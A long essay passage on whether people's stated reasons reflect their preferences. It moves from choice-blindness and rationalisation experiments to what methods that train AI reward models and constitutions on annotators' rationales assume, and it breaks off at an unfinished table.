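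The classification could also count a participant who rejected a rule and broke it as doing so intentionally even if she changed none of her answers, but it counted her as having made a mistake only if she changed at least one choice. Tired participants who left their answers alone would therefore have inflated the intentional share. Herweg and colleagues respond that people changed their minds about the rule in 29 percent of the intentional cases, compared with 3 percent of the mistakes. But in about 70 percent of the intentional cases the person's view of the rule never changed, and we cannot tell how many of these people had thought about it again.

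### Arguments for and against the principle

A different line of experiments concerns the principle that Savage broke, known as the *sure-thing principle*. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* states that if you would prefer one option knowing that an event had happened, and would also prefer it knowing that the event had not happened, you should prefer it when you don't know whether the event happened.

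A draw from 100 tickets shows how people break it. The safe option pays €10 on tickets 1 to 25. The risky option pays nothing on tickets 1 to 5 and €14 on tickets 6 to 25. If tickets 26 to 100 pay €10 under either option, the safe option guarantees €10, and many people would take it. If tickets 26 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, neither option guarantees a payout, so the same people might take the risky one.

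This is inconsistent according to the sure-thing principle, because the options differ only on tickets 1 to 25, and each option pays the same on those tickets in both situations. Allais replies that certainty has value in itself, and only the first situation offers it.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind, showed them an argument against the choice they had made, and let them choose again. People kept breaking the principle. Herweg and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse (2024, 2025) have since confirmed this result with real payments and larger samples.

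In the 2024 experiment, 60 of the 147 participants broke the principle at first. They read Savage's case for keeping it, and 32 then changed their choices to follow it. The other 87 had respected the principle. They read Allais's case for breaking it, and 33 then broke it, nearly all in the way Allais defended. The rate of violations therefore hardly changed, although 65 people had switched between keeping the principle and breaking it.

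An opponent of the sure-thing principle can point out that explaining it did not make people follow it more overall. The same figures are also a problem for anyone who hopes to infer people's values from what they say after reflection. Each participant read only the argument against their own choice, and 44 percent then switched, either from keeping the principle to breaking it or the reverse. Some of these people's answers seem to have depended on which argument they had just read. They may have learnt something from it, or they may have had no settled view.

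However, the arguments worked better on some choices than on others. Before reading them, people broke the principle about as often in the direction Allais defended as in the opposite direction, which meant taking the risk when they could have had certainty and playing safe when they could not. Nobody has offered much of a defence of that pattern. After reading the arguments, 50 people broke the principle in Allais's direction and only 11 in the other. People were apparently more willing to keep a choice that broke the principle if they had a reason for it.

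### Which differences in design matter

This may also explain part of the gap between the results of Herweg and colleagues and those of Nielsen and Rehbeck. A participant who can barely remember her choice has little to say in its defense when she compares it with a simple, general rule. If she can see that the choice protected her from regret, she has a reason to weigh against the rule.

But regret cannot explain everything that Herweg and colleagues found. They gave a further 112 people the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which did not show which prizes would occur together, so these people could not have known which particular prize they would miss. Yet 45 percent of them broke transitivity at least once, compared with 28 percent of the earlier participants. Of all the clear violations in this group, including those by people who had never accepted the rule, 83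 percent counted as intentional.

The plainer format did eliminate violations of dominance. With the prizes listed in order, people could see at once which lottery was better, and nobody chose the worse one. More than half had done so at least once with the other displays. At least some of those choices probably did not express a considered preference, since a different layout was enough to prevent them.

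Nobody has yet tested the other differences separately. Leaving out the control rules or changing the wording may have made people less inclined to accept the standard rules. Showing people all their relevant choices together might make them notice that they keep breaking a rule because they don't want to follow it, or it might just give them more to read. Researchers would have to vary one feature at a time while keeping the lotteries the same.

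In both of Nielsen and Rehbeck's studies, in the replication and in the experiment by Herweg and colleagues, people who accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not accepted it. A person's sincere acceptance of a principle is therefore weak evidence of how she will choose when nobody reminds her of it. It is better evidence of what she will do when someone shows her that her choice conflicts with it, but how much better depends on the principle and on the reasons she can give for her choice.

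### From rules about lotteries to reasons for a choice

These participants accepted the rules before they chose, so they could not have accepted them to defend a choice. A shopper who mentions knit after picking up a pair of stockings may be giving that reason to defend her choice. If she is then shown that knit played no part, she might drop the reason more readily than Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants dropped transitivity, because she needed it only for that one pair. Or she might keep it to avoid looking foolish. We can't tell from the lottery experiments which is more likely.

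It is also much harder to tell when a choice conflicts with an ordinary reason than when it conflicts with transitivity. Anyone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has broken transitivity, whatever else she cares about. But an annotator can value accuracy and still pick the less accurate of two responses because it is kinder. To show her a real conflict, a researcher would need two responses that differed in accuracy and in little else that she cared about.

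The rules also concern the form of people's preferences, not their content. Transitivity, for example, is equally compatible with loving risk and hating it. Someone can give it up without losing anything she cares about, except a certain idea of consistency. By contrast, a person who learns that she has broken her own moral rule against harming the innocent may feel guilty, and then try harder to follow the rule or to explain why it did not apply. Someone choosing for a few dollars in a laboratory is under little pressure to do either.

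### Choosing a poster after listing reasons

In all these experiments, the researchers let people reconsider and took the result as a better guide to what those people wanted. But thinking about reasons can make a choice worse by the chooser's own standards.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 female students two posters of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous posters, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, supposedly just to organise their thoughts, and the experimenter later threw these pages away in front of them. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. All the students then rated the posters and were unexpectedly allowed to choose one to take home while nobody was watching.

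Of the 21 students who had not listed reasons, 20 took one of the paintings, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had. The researchers telephoned the students about 25 days later and reached 40 of them. They asked whether the students still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On these measures combined, the students who had listed reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

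At the start, these students had rated the posters they went on to choose above 8 on average on a nine-point scale, at least as high as most of the other students rated theirs. Wilson and colleagues think that people who list reasons concentrate on features that are easy to put into words. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is good about a Monet, and a student might even fault a painting of a haystack for its dull subject. In their view, the students then formed an opinion that fitted their reasons and chose accordingly, but over the following weeks they went back to judging pictures as they usually did.

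The experiment was small, and only six of the students who had listed reasons and were later reached by the researchers had taken a humorous poster. But the result fits earlier work by two of the same researchers. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), students who analysed why they liked various strawberry jams agreed less with expert ratings than students who did not. That result alone would not show that the analysis did harm, since a person is free to like a jam that experts dislike. The poster study is better evidence of harm because the students judged their own choices.

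Listing reasons changed which posters students took, at least in some cases, so a defender of the causal view could not dismiss the reasons as having had no effect. The reasons were also sincere, and the students expected nobody to read them. Yet the students who took the poster they liked without listing reasons ended up happier with it. For pictures on a bedroom wall, a choice someone makes without explaining it may be a better guide to her values than one she makes after giving reasons.

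The same may not hold where satisfaction is a poor measure of a good choice. A patient may be content with a soothing answer that gets the dose wrong, and being able to say what is wrong with the answer then matters more than how much she keeps liking it. Knowledge of the subject may also help. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while people who knew a lot did not. The well-informed were more likely to think of reasons that matched their existing attitudes.

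## The constitutive view: giving a reason helps to make it one's own

The students who listed reasons for liking a poster seem to have gone back to their old tastes within weeks. But people sometimes come to live by a reason they first gave for a choice that had quite different causes. The philosopher Jesse Summers, who argues that rationalisation has some benefits, gives the example of someone who stops eating meat because a best friend has stopped, but says it is for ethical reasons. Over time, this person may be persuaded by the reasons they keep citing and start avoiding meat because of them.

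According to the constitutive view, a person who cites ethics as their reason for not eating meat helps to make that reason their own by giving it. Ethics did not cause their first meatless meal, and they may not have cared much about it at the time, but citing it gave them something to live up to.

### From words to later choices

A reason usually applies to more than the choice it explains. Summers points out that if you say you bought a book because you want to write in it, you also imply that this is a good reason to buy a book, though not always a sufficient one. If you meant what you said, the same reason will count in favour of buying the next book you want to write in.

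Jefferson quotes another of Summers's examples, in which someone gives money to a beggar out of fear. Suppose the giver doesn't realise she was afraid, and thinks she gave because it is good to help people in need. She now sees herself as someone who gives for that reason. She then meets another beggar who seems just as needy. To stay consistent, she has to give again, find a difference between the two people, or add a condition, such as having cash to spare. Jefferson expects the pressure to stay consistent to be greater when a person has stated the reason in front of others. If the woman goes on to give because people are in need, the reason will have become true of her, although it was false the first time.

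In *The Self as Narrator*, the philosopher David Velleman explains why people might act to fit what they say about themselves. He starts from a robot that the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined, which narrates its own life as the adventures of a character called Gilbert. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert's story soon includes the blow. Velleman points out that a cleverer robot could also make its life fit the story. It might announce that it was going into the closet and then go in partly because it had said so. If it went somewhere else and got stuck, people might look for it in the closet.

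Velleman thinks people do this all the time. Someone pottering about the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home" because saying so will get them moving. Someone with a hand hovering over a dish of sweets says "No, I won't", which may be enough to stop them. Both understand that their words will affect what they do.

In *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy*, Velleman (2000) looks for support in psychological research but admits that most of it is indirect. Experimenters usually elicit the wish for consistency by putting it under strain, so they do not observe it working normally. Some of the research concerns predictions or labels, not reasons. For example, people who predict that they will vote turn out at a higher rate than average. Velleman infers that some of them voted because they had said they would, but the comparison alone could also be explained by people knowing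 their own habits. Jefferson cites a study in which children became tidier when told that they were tidy than when told that tidiness was important.

### Living up to a reason

Strijbos and de Bruin argue that we should judge what people say about their own minds partly by what they do afterwards. In their version of the stockings study, position determines which pair a woman chooses, but she says she prefers it for its knit. From then on, she buys only stockings with that knit and recommends them to her friends. She says she had never thought about her taste in stockings before the study, but the pattern stayed with her. She was wrong about why she chose the first pair, but she has since made it true that she prefers that knit.

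Stating a reason is not always enough. In their example, a parent puts family above promotion but keeps working late, and eventually the other parent wants them to find out what keeps them at work and do something about it.

Strijbos and de Bruin take this idea from the philosopher Victoria McGeer, who calls it *self-regulation*. In her account, other people trust what we say about our own minds to the extent that we can live up to it. We therefore also need to manage the habits, moods and surroundings that easily undermine good conclusions. The parent might ask a colleague to send them home at five, or arrange to collect the children from school so that somebody is waiting.

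Moran objects that such techniques amount to manipulating oneself from the outside. If I produce a desire in myself this way, he thinks, I am still passive towards it, because I did not form it by judging that its object was worth wanting. Strijbos and de Bruin reply that it matters why the person uses the technique. Someone who takes drugs when depressed may just be giving in to a craving, but someone who goes for a run or calls a friend can have a good reason for doing so. This seems right about the parent, who asks a colleague for help in order to act on the judgement that the children matter more.

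The recruiter who said she chose Tim over Arya because of his experience could similarly start removing names and photographs from applications, so that experience is more likely to determine her next choice. If she changes nothing and her choices keep showing the same bias, we have less reason to think that her remark committed her to anything.

### Learning from instinct and habit

*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) offers a different explanation of why rationalising could be useful. Instincts, habits and social norms guide behaviour alongside reasoning, and they often contain useful information because evolution or experience has shaped them. Cushman thinks people extract some of this information by inventing beliefs and desires that would have made their behaviour rational, and then adopting them.

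His simplest example is an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct. The infant did not believe that heights were dangerous. If it then interprets its behaviour as if it had believed this, and adopts the belief, it learns something true. Its explanation of why it pulled back is false, but the belief may help it plan a safer route next time.

Learning from one's own behaviour is different from making a commitment. The woman who gave to the beggar out of fear put pressure on herself to help people in need, even though her fear had nothing to do with their need. For Cushman, the cause of the behaviour matters, because we could learn nothing from a useless instinct. The infant has also made no promise, so it could later give up its belief about heights without failing to live up to anything.

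All the stockings had the same knit, so the shopper's habit of choosing from the right could not have taught her which knit is best. If she concludes from her choice that a fine knit makes stockings better, she has not learnt this from the habit, but she can still commit herself to looking for a fine knit in future.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2022), suggests more broadly in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* that people derive values by looking back on behaviour that had many unrelated causes, asking what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve by it, and adopting that goal. One possible example is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to display a small sign are much more likely to agree later to a big, ugly one with a similar message. Perhaps they infer from agreeing to the small sign that the cause matters to them,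 and then act accordingly.

This process does not require anyone to state a reason, but a stated reason could influence its outcome. Benson-Tilsen leaves open how people choose between the many goals that would fit their past behaviour. A woman with a small sign in her garden might care about its message, or about getting on with the neighbour who asked her to put it up. If she tells a friend that she put it up to support its message, she may become more likely to adopt that goal than the other.

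Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the idea is hard to test. For example, the essay does not explain when people will instead behave worse after doing something good, as if they had earned permission. It does suggest a way to tell whether people have adopted a goal or merely display it to others, since those who have adopted it should keep pursuing it when nobody is watching.

### Coming to prefer the rejected face

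Choice-blindness experiments provide more direct evidence that people change to fit a choice they believe they made. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked 40 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. Participants explained six of their choices while holding a photograph, but in three of these cases the experimenter had secretly given them the face they had rejected. They also rated both faces in each pair. They then chose from every pair again, without swaps, and finally rated each face on its own.

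When there had been no swap, people chose the same face again 93.3 percent of the time, but after a swap they returned to their original choice only 56.6 percent of the time. The second figure includes the third of swaps that people noticed, either at the time or afterwards. When they had not noticed the swap, it fell to 43.8 percent, so more often than not they now chose the face they had originally rejected.

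The last figure probably exaggerates the effect, because people may be more likely to miss a swap if they had only a slight preference. That does not explain the difference between 93.3 and 56.6 percent, because the researchers decided at random which pairs to swap. In the final ratings, on a ten-point scale, people rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other when there was no swap, but only 0.2 points higher after a swap.

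Holding the rejected photograph also gave people more time to look at it, which could have made them like it more. To check this, the researchers had 20 other people look for ten seconds at faces they had rejected, without pretending that they had chosen them. These people returned to their original choice 78.3 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent in a group of 20 whom the experimenter had deceived. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

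However, everyone in the deceived groups both believed that they had chosen the face and explained why, so the researchers could not tell whether the belief or the explanation had changed their preferences. Cushman describes an experiment in which the belief alone may have been enough. Researchers tricked people into thinking that they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece, and people came to like the one they thought they had chosen.

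### Political opinions a week later

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tried to separate the effect of giving reasons from that of accepting a false answer. Across two experiments in Sweden, 372 people marked how far they agreed with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. One statement proposed moving control of schools from local councils to the state. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant, two of which a tablet had secretly moved to the other side of the midpoint.

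Half of the participants only read the statements and their answers aloud. The others also explained why they held those opinions. The experimenter avoided joining in, and participants could change any answer that looked wrong. They corrected about half of the false ones. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

The table gives the average shift towards the false answer among people who had accepted it, estimated from both experiments together.

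| What people did | Minutes later | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the false answer | About 20 points | About 10 points |
| Confirmed it and explained it | About 30 points | About 20 points |

Answers that the tablet had not altered hardly changed on average. After a week, 41 percent of the accepted false answers in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second were on the opposite side from the person's original opinion, compared with 12 and 17 percent of the unaltered answers. This is impressive for one conversation with no follow-up, especially since Strandberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar effect on preferences for faces had disappeared after a week.

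The evidence that explaining an answer strengthens the change is less secure. People who had to explain their answers corrected the false ones about ten percentage points more often, so those who still accepted one may have had weaker opinions than those who accepted one without explaining it. Across all false answers, accepted or corrected, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift minutes later, and in both experiments this difference could have been due to chance. People's initial confidence did not predict how far they shifted, which gives some reason to doubt that weaker opinions explain the result. But random assignment no longer fully protects the comparison in the table from differences between the groups.

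People who talked for longer about an accepted answer did not shift further either, although times ranged from 36 seconds to more than four minutes. Time is a crude measure of how seriously someone argues. Among people who eventually corrected a false answer, those who had spent longer on it did shift further towards the false answer. The researchers noticed that some of them began defending it before they changed it.

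Strandberg and colleagues think that people infer their opinions partly from what they believe they have said, and that arguing for a view gives them further evidence that they hold it. A participant who remembers defending state control of schools might reasonably conclude that she supports it. This would be closer to learning about oneself than to keeping a commitment. The researchers say that public commitment may also be part of the explanation, but their experiments cannot separate the two.

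They also measured people's positions, but not whether people later applied their reasons to other issues. Suppose a participant said that state control would make schools fairer. A week later, she might still support it without giving fairness any more weight when she thinks about health care or taxes. To show that the reason had become her own, we would need to see it influence other choices.

Tierney and Uhlmann's *Quantifying the prevalence and adaptiveness of behavioral rationalizations* describes an experiment that comes closer to this. Uhlmann and three other psychologists (2009) asked people about moral dilemmas that involved sacrificing someone. The victim's race affected whether participants endorsed judging acts by their consequences or held that some acts are wrong even if they do more good. Participants then applied the same principle to a second dilemma, in which the victims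 were of a different race. A principle adopted to justify one judgement can therefore affect the next. Tierney and Uhlmann call this initial evidence and want more studies.

### What makes a reason more than a planted idea

In the political experiments, people's new opinions began when a tablet moved a mark they had made. If living up to a reason makes it one's own, then an experimenter, an advertiser or a political party could give people values by tricking them into defending choices they never made. Most of us would call this manipulation, even if the victims later acted on what they had said.

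Requiring people to come up with their reasons themselves does not help. Strandberg's participants invented their own arguments, and the experimenter supplied only the position. We also get many ordinary values from other people. Summers's vegetarian might never have thought about meat without a friend's example, but it would be strange to conclude that the vegetarian's later concern for animals was not their own.

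The experimenters' intention to change people's answers matters to whether they wronged the participant, but it does not explain the difference, because it does not show whether the opinion is hers. If a fault in the tablet had moved the mark instead, nobody would have manipulated her, yet she would have had no better reason to think that she held the opinion.

A more promising test is to tell the participant that the tablet moved her answer and see what she still thinks. If she supports the proposal only because she believes she always did, learning the truth should undermine her support. But she may have noticed an advantage she had overlooked while she was defending the proposal, and she can still believe in that advantage after learning about the trick. Likewise, the shopper who comes to love a certain knit can learn that the stockings' position decided her first choice and still have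 her reason to buy the same stockings again.

Strandberg and colleagues told participants about the false answers only after the final ratings, so we do not know how many of the new opinions would have passed this test. They deny that the results reveal a flaw in people's attitudes, and are encouraged that people can find support for a position they had opposed. They also acknowledge that others could misuse the method. People can benefit from considering the other side, but these participants did not know they were doing so.

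Disclosure may also come too late. After a week, the participant might have repeated her new opinion to friends and thought of more arguments for it. If she keeps it when she learns the truth, this may only show how well the trick worked. A better test would also present the case for her original answer with equal care. We could then see which reason she acts on later, when nobody is reminding her of either.

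The constitutive view alone cannot distinguish forming a value from being manipulated, because in both cases a person may give a reason and then live up to it. So we also ask whether she would endorse the reason after informed reflection, as on the endorsement view. The constitutive view explains how she could come to have a reason that she later endorses, even if she did not have it when she first spoke.

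### Bad principles and respectable reasons

A person can also form a bad value without anyone deceiving them. Jefferson accepts that self-consistency can make people kinder or more honest, but adds that it can also commit them to bad principles. The woman who walks past a beggar and says he would only spend the money on drugs now has a justification for walking past the next one. Jefferson also gives the example of a consultant who overcharges clients slightly at first, gets used to it, and gradually charges for more and more time.

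In Jefferson's view, the danger comes from the principle someone endorses, not from its failure to cause the original behaviour. An accurate explanation could also do harm. A man who admits that he failed to confront a bully because he is "a bit of a coward" may find it harder to stand up to the next one, and might do better if he were less honest with himself. The constitutive view could still be right about what people value, because people can value bad things. But this means we cannot treat a value as good just because someone has lived up to it.

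A respectable reason can also hide a prejudice. Tierney and Uhlmann cite research on people who showed negative associations with overweight people in indirect tests. They were more likely to favour raising insurance premiums for overweight employees, but justified the policy as cost-effective. Tierney and Uhlmann doubt that these people would welcome this bias's influence if they knew about it, and think most would try to correct for it.

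Suppose one of these people starts to care about cost-effectiveness. She might then support higher premiums for anyone whose habits are expensive to insure, including slim people with dangerous hobbies. If she applies the argument only to overweight employees, we should suspect that it mainly serves her prejudice. But applying it more widely would not show that she is unprejudiced. In the experiment on moral dilemmas, people who had chosen a principle partly because of the first victim's race could look impartial when they applied it to the next case.

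The speaker's confidence doesn't help much here. Tierney and Uhlmann cite Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), who found that people who rationalised their hiring decisions discriminated more by gender, yet considered themselves more objective. This counts against Cushman's claim that rationalisation improves later reasoning, although Cushman claims only that it does so on average.

It is also unclear how often people form values this way. According to Tierney and Uhlmann, studies that follow people over time suggest that attitudes predict later behaviour much better than behaviour predicts later attitudes. The experiments show that people can adopt a view after defending it, but in ordinary life, most of what people say about their choices may come from attitudes they already had.

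### When an idle reason comes to express a value

If the constitutive view is right, a reason may express no value when someone first gives it but come to express one later. Two annotators might both choose the right-hand response because of its position and give "more accurate" as their reason, though neither cares much about accuracy. One never thinks about the phrase again. The other takes it seriously and starts looking up dates and figures, and after a few months she is rejecting well-written answers because of small mistakes.

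On the first day, the annotators' rationales had the same words and the same kinds of causes, and neither expressed a concern for accuracy. By the end, if the first annotator wrote the same phrase, she would be expressing that concern. Her later conduct shows that she has come to value accuracy, but it does not change what she valued on the first day.

Strijbos and de Bruin are less definite about when the preference formed in their example of the stockings. They suggest that the shopper may have formed it during the study, at a moment she was not fully aware of, and that her remark was then part of forming it rather than a confabulation. That is plausible if she noticed the knit while looking for something to say and immediately liked it. If she came to like it only after months of buying the same stockings, her original remark did not yet express a preference for it. We could find out more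 by asking her the next day to choose between two pairs with different knits.

Later conduct also depends partly on opportunity. The second annotator might have lost her job that evening and never compared two responses again. It would be odd if this decided whether her rationale had expressed a value that morning. It is more natural to say that writing the rationale started a change in the first annotator that the second never had the chance to make at work.

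So a researcher who wants to know what either woman values now would have to look at what she has done since she wrote the rationale. But asking her more questions could affect the result. Johansson and colleagues point out that measuring any preference might change it. If the first annotator must explain every choice, her later labels may show a concern for accuracy that she would not have developed if nobody had asked.

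## What methods that train on explanations assume about them

Researchers have proposed several ways to use annotators' written reasons in training. Each makes sense only on some accounts of what it is to give a reason. The researchers seldom say which account they assume, but we can often infer it from how they use the reasons.

### Why a label is not enough

A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one response, the chatbot apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, longer response, it promises a respectful conversation, admits that it doesn't know the words "flurk" and "glooben", and asks for more context. An annotator preferred the longer response.

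*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset that includes annotators' written justifications. An annotator preferred the longer of two responses and, in the justification, wrote about tone, calling the shorter response a little snarky and its request for English dismissive. A developer who saw only the label might guess that the annotator wanted more detail and train a model to write at greater length, whereas one who read the justification would train it to be more welcoming.

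Bell and colleagues say that justifications bring them closer to annotators' "true underlying reasoning", which is the causal view. The example doesn't show that the annotator's reason caused the choice, because the preferred response was both friendlier and longer. If the annotator chose it for its length, the guess about detail was closer to the actual cause. The remark about tone could still be the better guide to what the annotator wants from a chatbot, but only the endorsement view justifies using it that way.

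### From reasons to a constitution

In AI training, a *constitution* is a list of principles in ordinary language that developers train a model to follow. In an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model guesses which principles might explain a set of preference labels. Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from the justifications instead:

1. A language model rewrites each justification as one or more general principles. For example, an annotator praised a response for setting out a structured plan, and the model turned this into advice to provide clear outlines.
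2. A clustering program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the five most central principles in each group as a single principle.
4. A language model tests each summary on the original pairs of responses. It picks the response that fits the principle better, or declares the principle irrelevant, and the researchers compare its picks with the annotators' choices.

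The score for each principle is:

score = correct predictions / (pairs where the principle is relevant + 9)

The added 9 lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle that is relevant to 100 pairs and correct on 70 of them scores 0.64, while one that is relevant to ten pairs and correct on nine scores 0.47.

The five highest-scoring principles make up half of a ten-point constitution. The other half comes from the PRISM survey, in which people described how AI systems should behave in general. Bell and colleagues ranked these principles by how closely the statements in each group agreed, because there were no choices between responses for the principles to predict.

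They added the survey because annotators seldom write about problems that today's models mostly avoid. Safety-related words appeared in 2.5 percent of the HelpSteer2 justifications and 10.7 percent of the PRISM statements. Fairness-related words appeared in 0.7 and 11.5 percent.

Bell and colleagues then showed 51 people this grounded constitution and one inferred from labels alone. Forty-one preferred the grounded constitution for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI behaviour across the United States. Forty-three rated it higher for moral grounding, and only two rated the other higher. The gap was smaller for coherence, where 25 people favoured the grounded constitution, nine favoured the other and the rest saw no difference.

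This is good evidence that people liked the grounded constitution, but weak evidence that the rationales caused this. When participants explained their preferences, all 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured it. But its principles about avoiding harm and acting without bias probably came from the survey, since annotators rarely mentioned either. To isolate the effect of rationales, researchers would have to compare ten principles drawn from rationales with ten drawn from labels.

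Another 50 people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time, without seeing the full lists. They gave the two sets similar ratings. The largest gap, on fairness, favoured the labels-only principles by 4.33 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. Bell and colleagues infer that people judge a constitution partly by how its principles work together. People who see a full list may also notice that it never mentions harm, which they could not notice from a single principle.

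### What scoring by prediction leaves out

The fourth step fits the causal view much better than the endorsement view. If a principle describes what caused the annotators' choices, it should predict those choices. But suppose many annotators write that answers should not contain padding, yet usually pick the longer answer. "Avoid padding" would predict fewer than half of their choices and drop out of the constitution, even if all of these annotators would be annoyed to learn that length had swayed them.

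The principle "Give detailed answers" would do well on the same data. At least three of the ten principles in the labels-only constitution are instructions to give detailed or comprehensive answers. People may want such answers from a chatbot, or the principles may reflect the bias towards length that Chen and colleagues found in PRISM.

A high score also doesn't show that a principle influenced the annotators' choices. If longer answers tend to be more accurate, "be accurate" will predict the choices of annotators who simply preferred longer answers. So the scoring can keep a principle that had no effect, as well as discard one that people endorse.

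The step does help remove principles that the language model garbled or that came from an eccentric justification. Bell and colleagues also warn that a good score does not show public support, and say that the people affected should discuss and ratify any constitution before a developer uses it. But those people cannot ratify a principle that the scoring has already removed. A developer who accepts the endorsement view could show them some low-scoring principles too, along with how often annotators' choices went against each one.

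### Finding the features that drive choices

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) study the problem of qualities of responses that usually occur together. They treat each pair of responses as a treatment, as in a drug trial, and the annotator's label as the outcome. They want to predict what people would choose if a response were, for example, more concise but otherwise the same.

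Ordinary preference data makes this difficult. Suppose two qualities have a correlation of ρ, and that differences between responses follow a bell curve. The share of pairs in which one response is better on the first quality and the other is better on the second is:

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

The two qualities conflict in half of all pairs when they are uncorrelated, but in only 14 percent when their correlation is 0.9, so a reward model then has few examples from which to learn which quality matters more.

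Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated this with responses that already had scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated artificial labels from a rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions the rest, then trained reward models on the labels but not the scores. When they tested the models on new pairs in which the two qualities conflicted, accuracy was 64.5 percent if the qualities had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8 percent if their correlation had been 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent, so a developer who tested only on such pairs would have missed most of the problem.

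They suggest asking annotators for short rationales and using these as "weak supervision signals" for the features behind the labels. Suppose an annotator picks a response that is both truthful and obedient, and writes that the other one got a date wrong. That rationale would point the reward model towards truthfulness. The proposal relies on the causal view, since rationales can only help identify what drove a choice if they tend to name it.

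Calling the supervision weak allows for some mistakes in the explanations, which may cancel out if they are random. They will not cancel out if many people choose responses by length but write "more accurate" as their reason. The reward model would then learn to attribute those choices to accuracy. This is an error on the causal view, but a developer who accepts the endorsement view might be pleased with the result.

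Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, which would provide a check on the rationales. If people who give "more accurate" as their reason don't favour the more accurate of two otherwise similar responses, their rationales should not count as evidence of what drives their choices. The proposal remains untested because neither of the paper's experiments used rationales.

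The second experiment concerns another use of reasons, finding out what an annotator was trying to do. People who check whether a chatbot is helpful write different prompts from people who check whether it is harmless. When each group in the training data saw only its own kind of prompt, reward models correctly predicted a group's preferences on the other kind less than 55 percent of the time. When the researchers mixed the prompts evenly, accuracy rose to between 60 and 64 percent, depending on the model.

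The researchers told these models each annotator's objective. In practice a developer would not know the objective, and the researchers suggest that rationales could help reveal it. For this purpose, the reason need not have caused the choice it accompanies, as long as the annotator's objective influences her choices in general. Someone who writes "this could get somebody hurt" was probably checking for harm, even if she clicked on that response because of its position.

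Other researchers are more explicit about what they take a reason to be. *Recon* (2026) presents a method for predicting what a user will do, in which a language model writes the reasoning that might have led to the user's past actions. The paper distinguishes the reasoning that prompted an action from an explanation that a model produces after seeing the action. If someone orders orange juice, "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit, but only the second explains why she didn't order water. By contrast, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) sorts the reasons people gave in PRISM into seven categories and states that this is not a causal account of their preferences. That is a safer way to describe the data, but a developer would still need to justify training on it.

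### Letting people correct the inferred reason

An annotator asked to explain a choice in a blank text box may write the first respectable reason that comes to mind. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) instead show people what a preference model would infer from their choice and let them correct it.

A language model writes reasons for choosing either side of many sample pairs and condenses them into ten or fifteen dimensions, such as how emotional a film is. The researchers then score each option on each dimension. Someone who picks *The Color Purple* over the spoof *Meet the Spartans* might see a statement that she loves highly emotional films. In one version, she can keep or remove the statement. In another, she can change it to say that she merely likes such films, is indifferent to them, or would rather skip them.

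The model combines her choices and corrections by finding the weights, θ, that make this sum as small as possible:

misfit with her choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is the usual penalty for failing to predict her choices. The second keeps the weights from becoming extreme. In the third, θ̄ stands for the weights that her corrections suggest, so the sum grows as the model's weights move away from those. Her corrections have no effect if μ is zero, and a larger μ gives them more influence relative to her choices.

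On the causal view, a developer has reason to set μ at whatever level best predicts new choices. If people stand by their corrections on reflection, the endorsement view could justify a higher level, even one that predicts those choices somewhat less accurately.

In experiments on moral dilemmas, with 450 people, and on films, with 449, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that corrections could improve predictions of choices the model had not been given, and that people consistently preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves. This is more encouraging than Chen and colleagues' finding that people's ratings of their reasons did not improve predictions. Correcting a specific claim may draw more on what people know about themselves than rating how much a factor such as "creativity" mattered.

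Most of the annotators in Wu's choice-blindness study went along with a false statement about which response they had picked, so people may also accept a flattering but false description of why they picked it. The improved predictions are therefore better evidence for the method than people's approval of the descriptions.

### Is there a preference behind the label?

So far we have assumed that the choice expresses some preference, even if the annotator misdescribes it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) also question this assumption in *Position*. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

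According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference tends to be stable over time and across changes of wording, to predict what the person does, and to fit with their related attitudes. They looked for both kinds of stability in existing data.

In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated exactly the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases by what seemed to have gone wrong:

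| Category | What lies behind the rating | Cases |
|---|---|---|
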